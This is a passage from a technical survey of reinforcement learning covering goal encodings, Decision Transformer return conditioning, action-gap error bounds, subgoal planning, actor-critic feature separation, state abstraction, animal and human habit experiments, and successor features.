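The same random numbers had a large effect when Sakib and colleagues used them to describe the agent's own position. Adding them to the agent's observation instead of using them as the goal code made a difference of 39.6 points in the large maze.

This method needs a map to assign a code to each cell, so they also tried one that doesn't. They computed 256 sines and cosines from the agent's two coordinates and added these to the observation. GCIVL's success rate rose from 32 to 84 per cent with learned goal codes and from 16 to 71 per cent with raw goals.

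None of this gave the agent new information, because its observation already included both coordinates. In Hyeon and colleagues' terms, the representation error stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from a lower modelling error. An agent can therefore fail two times in three even when its observation contains all the information it needs to choose the right action.

Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why the extra features help. A larger network made no difference, and rescaling the coordinates to match the other inputs reduced success from 32 to 7 per cent. They think the features make it easier for the network to tell positions apart.

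Exact distances were more useful with a different network. The standard one joins the observation and the goal code into one long list of numbers. When Sakib and colleagues instead used *cross-attention*, which lets the agent's state determine how much weight each landmark gets, GCIVL gained 33 points with exact codes but only 4 with learned ones. The agent apparently couldn't use the better distances until its network had a suitable way to process them. The benefit didn't carry over to robot arms, where cross-attention lowered success on a single-cube task by 3.6 points.

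These findings also make it harder to interpret other experiments. Park and colleagues tested exact distances on a puzzle called Lights Out, in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours on or off. Describing each board by its distances from 64 random boards made agents learn faster and succeed more often, even though every board already had a unique description. But Park and colleagues described both the current board and the goal this way, so the gain may have come from the new description of the current board.

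With the robot arms, too, an action-based code may work better because it contains more information about the action, presents that information in a more usable form, or both. Only the grid experiment separates these two explanations, since it uses calculated policies instead of trained networks.

### Agents that receive a total reward instead of a goal

Some agents receive a single number by design. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict actions from recorded behaviour. The network's input includes recent states and actions and the *return-to-go*, the total reward the agent went on to collect in the recording. To use the trained agent, the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the agent receives it.

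Their introductory example is a search for the shortest path through a network of nodes, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. They trained the agent only on random walks, but it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible return. One number was enough here because the goal node stayed the same, so the agent could learn during training which way to go from each node.

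This would not work if the goal varied and nobody told the agent which one applied. Suppose its recordings come from the corridor, half with a target at 3 and half with a target at −3. At cell 0, a requested return of −3 fits both targets. Taking a step doesn't show the agent which target applies, because the reward is −1 in both directions and the request changes to −2 either way. The true value, in contrast, would fall after a wrong step. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes the return-to-go as making the agent aware of its distance to the target, but distance alone doesn't tell the agent which way to go.

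The approach did well on standard benchmarks, where each task has one fixed objective. Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7 on nine sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method, scored 63.9.

#### Reward commands against goal commands

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a simple network to predict actions from the current state and a command. They compared two kinds of command, an average future reward and a state to reach.

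| Task | Reward command | Goal command |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 67 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 6 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 4 | 35 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1 | 54 |

(Each maze score is the average for two sets of recordings, and the kitchen score is the average for three.)

Each of these tasks has one particular goal, so the agent never has to choose between goals with the same value. An agent given reward commands could in principle have learned the route to that one goal, so this result doesn't prove that a number can't replace a goal.

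A more likely explanation is that the two agents learn different things from the recordings. In the mazes, a run that never reaches the goal earns a reward of 0, wherever else it went, so all such runs look the same to an agent with reward commands. An agent with goal commands treats every state that a run later reached as a possible goal, so it can learn to reach all of them. It also receives the goal's location, which the other agent has to infer from rewards. Emmons and colleagues suspect that this spatial information helps it generalise.

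The network also made poor use of the rewards it did receive. Reward commands averaged 25.6 over the mazes, while imitating only the successful runs, with no command, averaged 41.4. Goal commands averaged 53.5.

In another test, they trained an agent on recordings of a walking robot, some from a mediocre policy and some from an expert. When they asked for a score of 100, the robot achieved about 70, and when they asked for 110, it achieved about 105. Whatever score they asked for, the result matched one of the two recorded policies, so the reward command could only switch the agent between them.

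#### What researchers have found since

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines a different problem with reward commands, which arises when outcomes are random. Suppose again that one action earns 5 for certain and another earns 0 or 9 with equal probability. Every recording with a return of 9 shows the gamble, so an agent asked for 9 always gambles and earns 4.5 on average. If it is asked for 5, it takes the certain 5, which is the better option.

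*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that agents asked for a high return favour actions with a chance of a very good outcome over actions that are best on average. They find the optimal policy only if outcomes are nearly certain or the requested return matches what an optimal policy would achieve. In the second case, whoever makes the request must already know the optimal value.

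The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that users must choose the requested return carefully, and that Decision Transformers may have trouble with *stitching*, or combining parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording shows. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that when rewards are rare, Decision Transformers often have no concrete advantage over a basic network trained only on selected recordings.

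*DT-JEPA* (2026) describes how later versions of Decision Transformer moved from giving the agent a return, which is a single number, to giving it future states, demonstrations and learned task descriptions. It concludes that the choice of what to give the agent is central to how well such agents generalise.

*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (2022), for example, adds a few steps from a demonstration of the task. In one test, a simulated cheetah has to run forward in one task and backward in the other. Both tasks can yield the same total reward, so the agent can't tell from the requested return which way to run, but it can from the demonstration. Without it, the agent would have to start running and infer the direction from its rewards, which is possible here because, unlike in the corridor, running the wrong way earns less.

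## How well do learned, inexact values pick actions?

An agent that chooses actions by value depends on the differences between neighbouring values, which can be tiny compared with the values themselves. In the corridor, an agent 49 cells from its target compares a neighbour worth −48 with one worth −50. If it estimates the nearer cell's value 3 per cent too low and the farther cell's 3 per cent too high, the farther cell looks better and the agent turns back. An agent two cells from its target compares −1 with −3, so the same kind of error would have to reach 50 per cent to make it turn back.

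### How much can small errors cost?

Suppose that every estimated state value is within ε of the true one, and that the agent has a correct map and knows the rewards. It always takes the action that looks best by its estimates, which researchers call acting *greedily*. Compared with an optimal agent, it loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, quotes this bound from a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. In a single step, the agent may overrate the states that follow a bad action by ε and underrate those that follow the best action by ε. The agent multiplies the values of next states by γ, so it can prefer the bad action only if that action is worse by at most 2γε. It can repeat such a mistake at every step, with each one counting γ times as much as the one before. The total loss is therefore at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is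 the bound.

With γ = 0.9 the agent can lose up to 18ε, and with γ = 0.99 up to 198ε. A two-room example reaches this limit. In the first room, each step of waiting gives a reward of −1.98. Moving to the second room gives a reward of 0, and so does waiting there. Both rooms have a true value of 0, but the agent estimates the first at +1 and the second at −1, so ε = 1. With γ = 0.99, staying in the first room looks worth −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, and leaving also looks worth −0.99. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it stays forever and loses a discounted total of 198.

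When each step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, all values lie between −100 and 0. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once the errors exceed about 0.5, which is 0.5% of that range. For an agent that compares action values directly, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε.

### The action gap

Many agents do far better than this. Farahmand's example is the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. An agent may solve it in the fewest possible steps while its action values are still far from correct.

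Inexact values can still pick the best action because of the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If every action value in that state is off by less than half the gap, the best action still ranks first, and more accurate values wouldn't change the agent's choice. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly, but a single wrong choice loses little value.

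In the undiscounted corridor, the gap between the values of the right and wrong moves is 2 in every cell, so an agent whose action values are all off by less than 1 never makes a wrong move, although the general bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Discounting shrinks the gap for distant targets because it makes a delay in the far future matter less. With γ = 0.99, the gap is 1.97 next to the target and about 0.1 when the target is 300 cells away, where errors of 0.05 are enough to make the agent move the wrong way.

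Farahmand turns this into a theorem for problems with two actions. Assume that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, weighting states by how often an optimal agent visits them. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. If the action values are off by at most ε, the average loss is at most

2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ)

The factor C measures how much more often the greedy agent may visit some states than an optimal agent would. It is at least 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, C = 100, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 if nothing is known about the gaps (ζ = 0) but only 0.04 if ζ = 1. C, and therefore the bound, becomes infinite if the greedy agent can stray into states that an optimal agent never visits.

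Farahmand also tested the idea on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. The algorithm computed action values in repeated rounds. After k rounds, the error in those values shrank like γᵏ, while the loss shrank roughly like γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 100 rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 170 and the loss by a factor of about 13,000.

#### Repeated mistakes

The action gap measures how much value an agent loses by taking one wrong action and then acting optimally, but an agent with wrong values may repeat its mistake. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but leads half the time to a bad state that the agent can't leave. Abstaining is worth 0, and eating once is worth slightly less, say −0.01. An error of just over 0.01 in the agent's values makes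 it eat at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy. With γ = 0.99, this policy is worth about −0.02, so the loss is twice that of eating once but still only a hundredth of what the general bound allows.

Bellemare and colleagues change the Bellman equation so that an action that leaves the agent in the same state is valued as if the agent would take it again. In the example, this widens the gap from 0.01 to about 0.02. They prove that the change never makes a suboptimal action look optimal.

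The difference matters most when each action has very little effect. In the bicycle simulation, the agent acts every hundredth of a second and needs at least 50,000 steps to reach a goal a kilometre away. It stores values on a coarse grid with cells covering 36 degrees of direction each, but a single step turns the bicycle by less than a fifth of a degree relative to the goal. The early policies circled the goal forever when learned with the usual equation, but soon reached it when learned with the modified one.

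### Distant goals

Park and colleagues used the corridor to calculate how often noise sends an agent the wrong way, as part of the argument for HIQL's planner. They assume that errors grow in proportion to the distance:

V̂(s,g) = V\*(s,g)(1 + σz)

Here V̂ is the learned value, σ sets the amount of noise, and z is a separate standard normal draw for each pair of state and goal.

Take σ = 0.1 and a target 49 cells to the right. The true values of the neighbouring cells, −48 and −50, differ by 2. Their errors have standard deviations of 4.8 and 5.0, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 6.9. The agent goes left if this error outweighs the true difference. That happens with probability Φ(−2/6.9), or about 39 per cent, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Tossing a coin would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. For a target T cells away,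 the general formula is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

A planner could instead choose subgoals seven cells away, using the same noisy values. It compares the cell seven steps to the right, worth −42, with the one seven steps to the left, worth −56. The difference is 14, and its error has a standard deviation of 7. The controller then heads for the chosen subgoal by comparing −6 with −8, a difference of only 2, but with an error whose standard deviation is 1. In both comparisons the difference is twice the standard deviation of its error, so each goes wrong with probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3 per cent. The agent moves the wrong way only if the planner or the controller errs, so the probability of a wrong move is at most about 4.6 per cent.

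Seven is the best spacing here because it is the square root of 49, which makes the two comparisons equally reliable. If the subgoals were one cell away, the planner would have to make the original noisy comparison, and the bound would return to 39 per cent.

These figures are for a single move. A trained network makes the same error each time the agent returns to a cell, so one cell where the estimates favour the wrong move can leave an agent that always follows them stepping back and forth forever. On a trip of 49 cells, even an error rate of 2.3 per cent would probably produce at least one such cell. An agent with some randomness in its policy could escape.

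#### Are neighbouring errors independent?

The calculation also assumes that errors in neighbouring cells are unrelated. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false when states are continuous and the network that estimates values is smooth. Such a network tends to overrate or underrate neighbouring states together, and these shared errors cancel when the agent compares the states. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the agent without subgoals goes wrong 18 per cent of the time instead of 39 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.99 it goes wrong 0.3 per cent of the time. The benefit of subgoals therefore depends on how much the errors vary from one state to the next.

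Park and colleagues measured the effect in mazes that agents see as images. The learned values became noisier with distance. For goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, an agent without subgoals chose the correct action 47.5 per cent of the time, and HIQL did so 59.9 per cent of the time. A method with subgoals only one step away scored 47.2 per cent, no better than the agent without subgoals, as the calculation predicts. HIQL's lead was smaller in the training mazes, where it scored 56.8 per cent and the agent without subgoals scored 49.3 per cent. Some of HIQL's advantage may therefore come from coping better with new mazes rather than from reducing noise. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

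### Are inaccurate values the main problem?

Researchers had usually blamed the weak results of offline agents on poor value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), using 15,488 training runs in eight environments. They first trained a value function and then used it to train an actor, so that they could vary each separately.

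They compared three ways of getting actions from action values. *Weighted imitation* copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values, as HIQL does. *Sampling* draws several actions from a policy that imitates the recordings and takes the one with the highest value. The *value-gradient* method shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises their estimated value, with a penalty for straying too far from the recordings. The table gives scores for values learned with IQL, which estimates optimal values, and with SARSA, which estimates the values of the recorded behaviour.

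| Task | Values | Weighted imitation | Sampling | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | IQL | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Walking robot | SARSA | 94 | 125 | 193 |
| Simulated cheetah | IQL | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Simulated cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 89 | 131 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | IQL | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walking robot, using the same values differently nearly doubled the score, while learning them differently had little effect. The value-gradient method roughly matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. One reason is that weighted imitation can only mix recorded actions. Another is that a few recorded actions with very large weights can dominate the training, so the actor overfits to them.

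The large maze was the exception. There, the choice of value-learning method mattered more than anything done afterwards. The maze has long runs and rare rewards, the conditions under which the corridor calculation predicts that noise will obscure the differences between actions.

Park, Frans and colleagues then tested how well actors handle states that the recordings don't cover. They let offline agents keep learning by acting in six environments and compared their actions with those of expert policies. In many of the environments, the agents' errors on recorded states stayed flat, while their errors on the states they visited themselves fell. The fall in these errors was the best predictor of better performance. Apparently, the agents had already learned about as much as they could about familiar states, and failed when a mistake led them to unfamiliar ones.

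A trained value function can help there too. At each step of a test run, they adjusted the actor's action a by

a ← a + β∇Q(s,a)

where the gradient is taken over actions and β sets the size of the adjustment. This raised performance on many tasks without any further training of the values. The value function therefore contained information about good actions that the actor hadn't picked up.

Long tasks were still difficult in 2026. In robot-arm experiments by Hyeon and colleagues, the agent that did best with two cubes had no planner and almost never succeeded with four. HIQL with an action-based encoding sometimes succeeded with four. This fits the argument for subgoals, but the two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors in the values.

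### Do the critic's features suit the actor?

Even when a critic's values are accurate, the information it uses to calculate them may not suit the actor. Many agents use one network for both actor and critic. Its early layers turn an observation into numbers called *features*, and separate outputs calculate the value and the action from them. Training the network to predict values therefore also changes the features the actor uses.

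*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the video game Ninja. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the best move in both is to the right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 at the end, so with γ = 0.99 the starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

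The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so a network has to recognise the level to predict the value. It might learn, for example, that a black background means a short level and a blue one a long level. This works on the training levels but doesn't help the agent decide how to play. If the actor comes to rely on such features, it may fail in a level with an unfamiliar background.

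As a remedy, Raileanu and Fergus give the critic its own network and train the actor's network to predict *advantages* instead of values. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than following the current policy. Moving right can have the same advantage in a short level and a long one, even though the values differ. They also train the actor's features so that another network can't use them to predict which of two observations came earlier in a run. This makes the features less likely to encode how many steps remain. After training on 200 levels per game, the agent set a new record on unseen levels of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark.

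#### An inspector on an assembly line

In Ninja, the critic needs information that the actor doesn't. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the actor also needs information that the critic doesn't. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the run early.

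The actor needs only one fact, whether the current part is defective. The value the critic estimates depends only on how many parts are left, because an optimal agent decides correctly every time and a correct decision earns the same reward whether the part is good or defective. The most compact features for exact values are therefore the same for a good part and a defective one whenever the same number of parts remain.

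Suppose there are ten parts, half of them defective, and the agent earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. An optimal agent earns 10. An actor that receives only the critic's features can't tell good parts from bad. If it rejects everything, it earns 5 on average. If it accepts everything, it earns about 1, because the run ends when it accepts a defective part. Garcin and colleagues conclude that always rejecting is the best such an actor can do, but this depends on the defect rate. If only one part in five is defective, accepting everything earns about 3.6 and rejecting everything earns 2.

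This is the corridor problem with states in place of goals. But a real critic may keep more than the minimum, so the example shows what can go wrong rather than what usually happens.

#### What separated networks learn

Garcin and colleagues therefore measured the information in the features of agents trained on Procgen. The table shows how that information changed when PPO, a standard algorithm, used separate networks for the actor and the critic instead of a shared one.

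| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The two networks specialised much as we would expect from the assembly line. The critic's features contained more information about the level and about how situations follow one another, and less about actions. Agents with separate networks also outperformed agents with a shared network four times as large.

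An actor can overfit when its features contain information about which level it is in. Garcin and colleagues prove that the difference between an agent's average reward on its training levels and on all levels is at most D√(2I/n), where n is the number of training levels, I is the amount of that information in nats, and D is the width of the range in which values can lie. With 200 levels and 1 nat of information, the difference is at most a tenth of that range.

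The rise in the actor's information about values is surprising, because nobody trained its separate network to predict them. But the critic still affects the actor indirectly, because its estimates determine which actions training reinforces. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent's observations contained more information about values after the separation, while the actor's features captured almost the same fraction of it. The critic had apparently steered the agent towards situations that reveal more about value, a kind of steering that generally made performance worse.

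These findings partly conflict with those of Raileanu and Fergus, who argue that separating the networks alone isn't enough. They cite earlier experiments in which actors made no progress on many games without training signals from the values. But Garcin and colleagues got better results from separation alone, and found that having the actor predict advantages made no noticeable difference to performance. How well separation works may depend on other details of the training.

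Information about values can help the actor. Two related algorithms also train the actor's features to predict values, which improves their performance when they use large and varied batches of data. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns values.

#### Features that predict actions can fail too

The table measures action information by how well the features before and after a move identify the action the agent *took*. Features can score high and still not be enough to choose the *best* action. Rakelly and colleagues prove this for a closely related objective, which trains features to identify the action taken between two observations. In their counterexample, the best agent that uses such features earns half the optimal reward. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the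 problem.

They demonstrated it with a simple game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The paddle's movement is enough to identify the action, so the features needn't record where the fruit is. Agents trained on these features learned more slowly and scored lower. Hyeon and colleagues' action-based goal encodings avoid this weakness because they predict which action suits a goal, rather than which action connects two observations.

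Another objective trains features to predict the next features from the current ones, without the action. It failed when the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current position doesn't help predict its next one, and the features left it out. Rakelly and colleagues prove that features that predict the next features from both the current ones and the action are enough to pick optimal actions for any reward that depends on the state. But these features must keep everything predictable, including much that the task doesn't require.

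### Which states can an agent treat as the same?

Features that merge two states put them in the same group. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman (2006) describe five ways of grouping states from their earlier paper, ordered from strictest to loosest. For each, they report whether an agent that sees only the group can find an optimal policy by planning with a model of the groups or by *Q-learning*, which estimates action values from experience.

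| States in a group share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Values may not settle, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The most compact critic on the assembly line keeps only the state value, a case that no row of the table covers. Grouping states by value alone can merge states that need different actions, and then no planning or learning method can recover the optimal policy.

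In the last row, an optimal policy exists for these groups, but an agent can fail to find it. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room where pressing a button earns 10, and the right door leads to a room where pressing a button earns 1. The best action in both rooms is to press, so this grouping merges them. Both doors now lead to the same group, and the agent has no reason to choose the left one. Keeping the value of the best action as well would separate the rooms. An agent therefore needs more information to learn a good policy than to follow one.

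Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world in which a state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour is never optimal, but how much worse it is than the best action depends on the current colour. A grouping that preserves all optimal action values must therefore keep the colour along with both coordinates. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, and one that preserves only the best action can drop Y too. Planning with X alone produces suboptimal policies.

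Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study groups of nearly equivalent states because, they point out, exact groupings rarely save much when no two situations are exactly alike. The more recent *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares the strictest kind of grouping with *bisimulation*, a related equivalence that can merge more states, and bounds the reward an agent loses when states are only approximately bisimilar.

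If groups are based on optimal action values that differ by at most ε within each group, and the agent uses one member's values for the whole group, its values are wrong by at most ε. By the bound from the start of this section, it then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is again 200ε when γ = 0.99.

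## What does an agent lose when its goal changes or must be combined with another?

Even exact values are correct only for the goal and the environment they were calculated for. V\* and Q\* keep only the total of the rewards along the agent's paths. The rewards depend on the goal, and the paths depend on how the environment works, so if the goal or the environment changes, the total is out of date.

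An agent starts at cell 0 in a ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a target at cell 3 and a reward of −1 per step. Following its stored values, it moves right and arrives in three steps. If the target moves to cell 7, three steps to the left of the start, the correct value at cell 0 is still −3, but an agent following the stored values still goes to cell 3. If the target stays at cell 3 and someone builds a wall between cells 2 and 3, an agent following the stored values goes to cell 2 and walks into the wall.

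An agent that stores the target and the map separately only has to change one entry and recalculate. It then finds the three steps to cell 7, or the seven steps around the ring to cell 3. But it must search again after every change, which stored values were meant to avoid. An agent that has learned V\*(s,g) for every target can handle a moved target by switching to the new g, but the wall makes its values wrong for many targets at once.

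An agent that keeps learning will eventually correct its value estimates. This can be slow, because each update relies on the estimates for neighbouring states, which may also be out of date.

### Rats and unwanted food

Psychologists have tested animals for this weakness by teaching them to get a reward and then changing how much they want it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food, so the rats couldn't learn the new value of pressing from its results.

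The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from which food the lever had produced. A rat that had stored only "pressing is worth 1" would have had no reason to press less.

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. After extensive training, rats went on pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call such behaviour *habitual*, and call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes with the value of the outcome.

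*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains both results with two controllers. One searches through the consequences of each action: pressing the lever delivers a pellet, and going to the food tray gets it. The other stores a single number for each action in each situation. When the pellet becomes worthless, the search immediately gives pressing a value of 0, but the stored number doesn't change.

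In their model, each controller also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and an action's value comes from whichever controller is more certain. Search gets more out of limited experience, because a new fact immediately affects the values of all earlier actions, but each step it looks ahead adds some error. In simulations, search therefore gave more certain estimates early in training, while the stored values gave more certain estimates for the lever after many trials.

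The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that can perform two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In the model, this is because their experience is spread over more actions and learning the stored values takes more data. Going to the food tray, which is only one step from the food, also remains sensitive, although Daw and colleagues find the evidence for this less persuasive.

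Brain lesion studies support the idea of separate controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, whereas rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

However, these experiments don't show that an overtrained rat stores a *value*. It could instead have learned to press whenever it sees the lever, which is how psychologists have traditionally described habits. An agent that stores only its policy would fail the same test. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also points out that the effect of extensive training isn't perfectly reliable in animals.

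### Do people form such habits?

In one experiment, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found the same shift in people. After three days of pressing keys for snacks, participants kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while participants with one day of training pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training.

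In one of these experiments, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students still responded to the signal for that side. Longer training made no clear difference.

Two of the attempts repeated the snack experiment. In the second, participants with one day of training made about 2,100 key presses on average, and those with three days made about 11,400. Both groups cut back on responding for the unwanted snack to a similar extent. In each attempt, the data were nearly four times as likely if the amount of training had no effect on this reduction as if it had one. De Wit and colleagues note that some people did keep responding for unwanted outcomes, and that even more training might have produced stronger habits.

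Other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found that the amount of training had no effect. Some concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit, since many participants in both groups kept pressing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. They used money, so that after devaluation one of the two outcomes was a loss. Among 107 participants, the amount of training again made no difference, and most people stopped working for the outcome that lost them money. Behaviour that looked habitual was more common among those who had misunderstood the change. In data from two of the earlier studies, it was also more common where devaluation had worked less well.

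In any test of stale values, if an agent keeps doing something after its goal has supposedly changed, its values may be out of date or its goal may not have changed.

The best evidence for habits in people comes from a phone game. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023), participants could search whenever they liked for gold that was worth real money. On the third or tenth day, the game announced that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day was worthless. Opening the game still had a small cost. According to the paper's statistical model, participants opened it about 88 per cent less often than the day before after short training, but only 77 and 72 per cent less often in two groups with long training. Even the longer-trained players mostly adapted, and an index calculated for each participant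 showed no difference between short and long training.

Experimenters can also change how the world works instead of what the participant wants, for example by making a key press prevent the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* and didn't find that longer training produced habits either. People in these experiments apparently don't rely on stored values alone. An artificial agent with only stored values can't adapt until it gets new experience.

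### Successor features

There is a compromise between storing values and searching again. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, φ · w. The features φ describe what happens at a step, such as how many apples the agent picks up, and the weights w describe how much the current goal values each feature. Instead of a value, the agent stores the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of all future features if it takes action a and then follows policy π:

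ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

The action value under that policy then follows from one multiplication:

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w

If the goal changes, the agent replaces w and multiplies again.

Suppose an agent collects fruit. It can end the run by taking a bag with 4 apples and 4 oranges from a counter, or it can enter a storeroom and take one of three crates, which hold 7 apples, 7 oranges, or 6 of each. The agent has learned one policy for collecting apples and another for collecting oranges. Under each policy, it enters the storeroom and takes the crate with 7 of that fruit. There is no discounting, and the successor features give the expected numbers of apples and oranges.

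| First action | ψ, apple policy | ψ, orange policy | Value, only apples count | Value, only oranges count | Value, both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Storeroom | (7, 0) | (0, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each value in the table is the higher of the two that the stored policies give. Choosing the action with the highest such value is called *generalised policy improvement*. If apples lose their value and only oranges count, the agent changes w from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and can immediately select the orange policy in the storeroom, so it would pass the test that overtrained rats fail.

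The last column shows the limits of the method. When both fruits count, the agent chooses the counter and gets 8, although the mixed crate in the storeroom is worth 12. This happens because the successor features of entering the storeroom are calculated as if the agent would then follow one of its old policies, and neither takes the mixed crate. If the agent were already in the storeroom, it would take the mixed crate, since doing so has successor features (6, 6) under either policy.

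The agent still earns more than the 7 that either old policy would have earned. Generalised policy improvement is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy from every state, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) states. The theorem behind this guarantee extends the policy improvement theorem from one policy to several.

Barreto and colleagues also prove that an agent does well on a new goal if it has learned a similar one. In a simple version of the argument, the rewards under the two goals differ by at most δ at each step. The value of every policy then differs by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best policy for the old goal loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the new one. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 2. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018)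 extends such guarantees to goals whose rewards are not an exact weighted sum of the features.

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes successor features as decoupling the reward from the workings of the environment. The separation is incomplete because the successor features still depend on both the environment and a policy, although the weights contain nothing about the environment. If someone moves the crates, the stored totals become out of date, just as ordinary values would.

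### Combining two tasks

An agent may also have to combine one goal with another. Suppose the agent is at cell 0 of the corridor, with target A at −1, target C at 1 and target B at 5. Each step reduces its total reward by 1, and the run ends when the agent chooses to stop on a target, so it can walk past C on its way to B. Stopping on A or B completes task 1, and stopping on B or C completes task 2. The agent has learned the values for each task and must now stop on a target that completes both.

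Only B is acceptable in both tasks, so the correct value is −5 and the agent should go right. But the stored value is −1 for task 1, because A is next door, and −1 for task 2, because C is. It seems natural to take the lower of the two values, since a state can only be good for both tasks if it is good for each. This gives −1. The action values don't help either:

| First move | Task 1 | Task 2 | Lower of the two | Correct value for both tasks |
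|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| Right | −3 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

Left and right are tied. If the agent breaks the tie by going right, the lower values at the next cell lead it immediately back to 0. An agent that starts anywhere left of cell 2 ends up moving back and forth around cell 0 forever.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this happens because an ordinary value describes only the acceptable target that can be reached with the lowest total penalty. Removing B would not change either task's value at cell 0. B can still be identified from the complete columns of state values, since cell 5 is the only cell where both values are 0. An agent could find B by working back from the values to the goals, but not by comparing values cell by cell.

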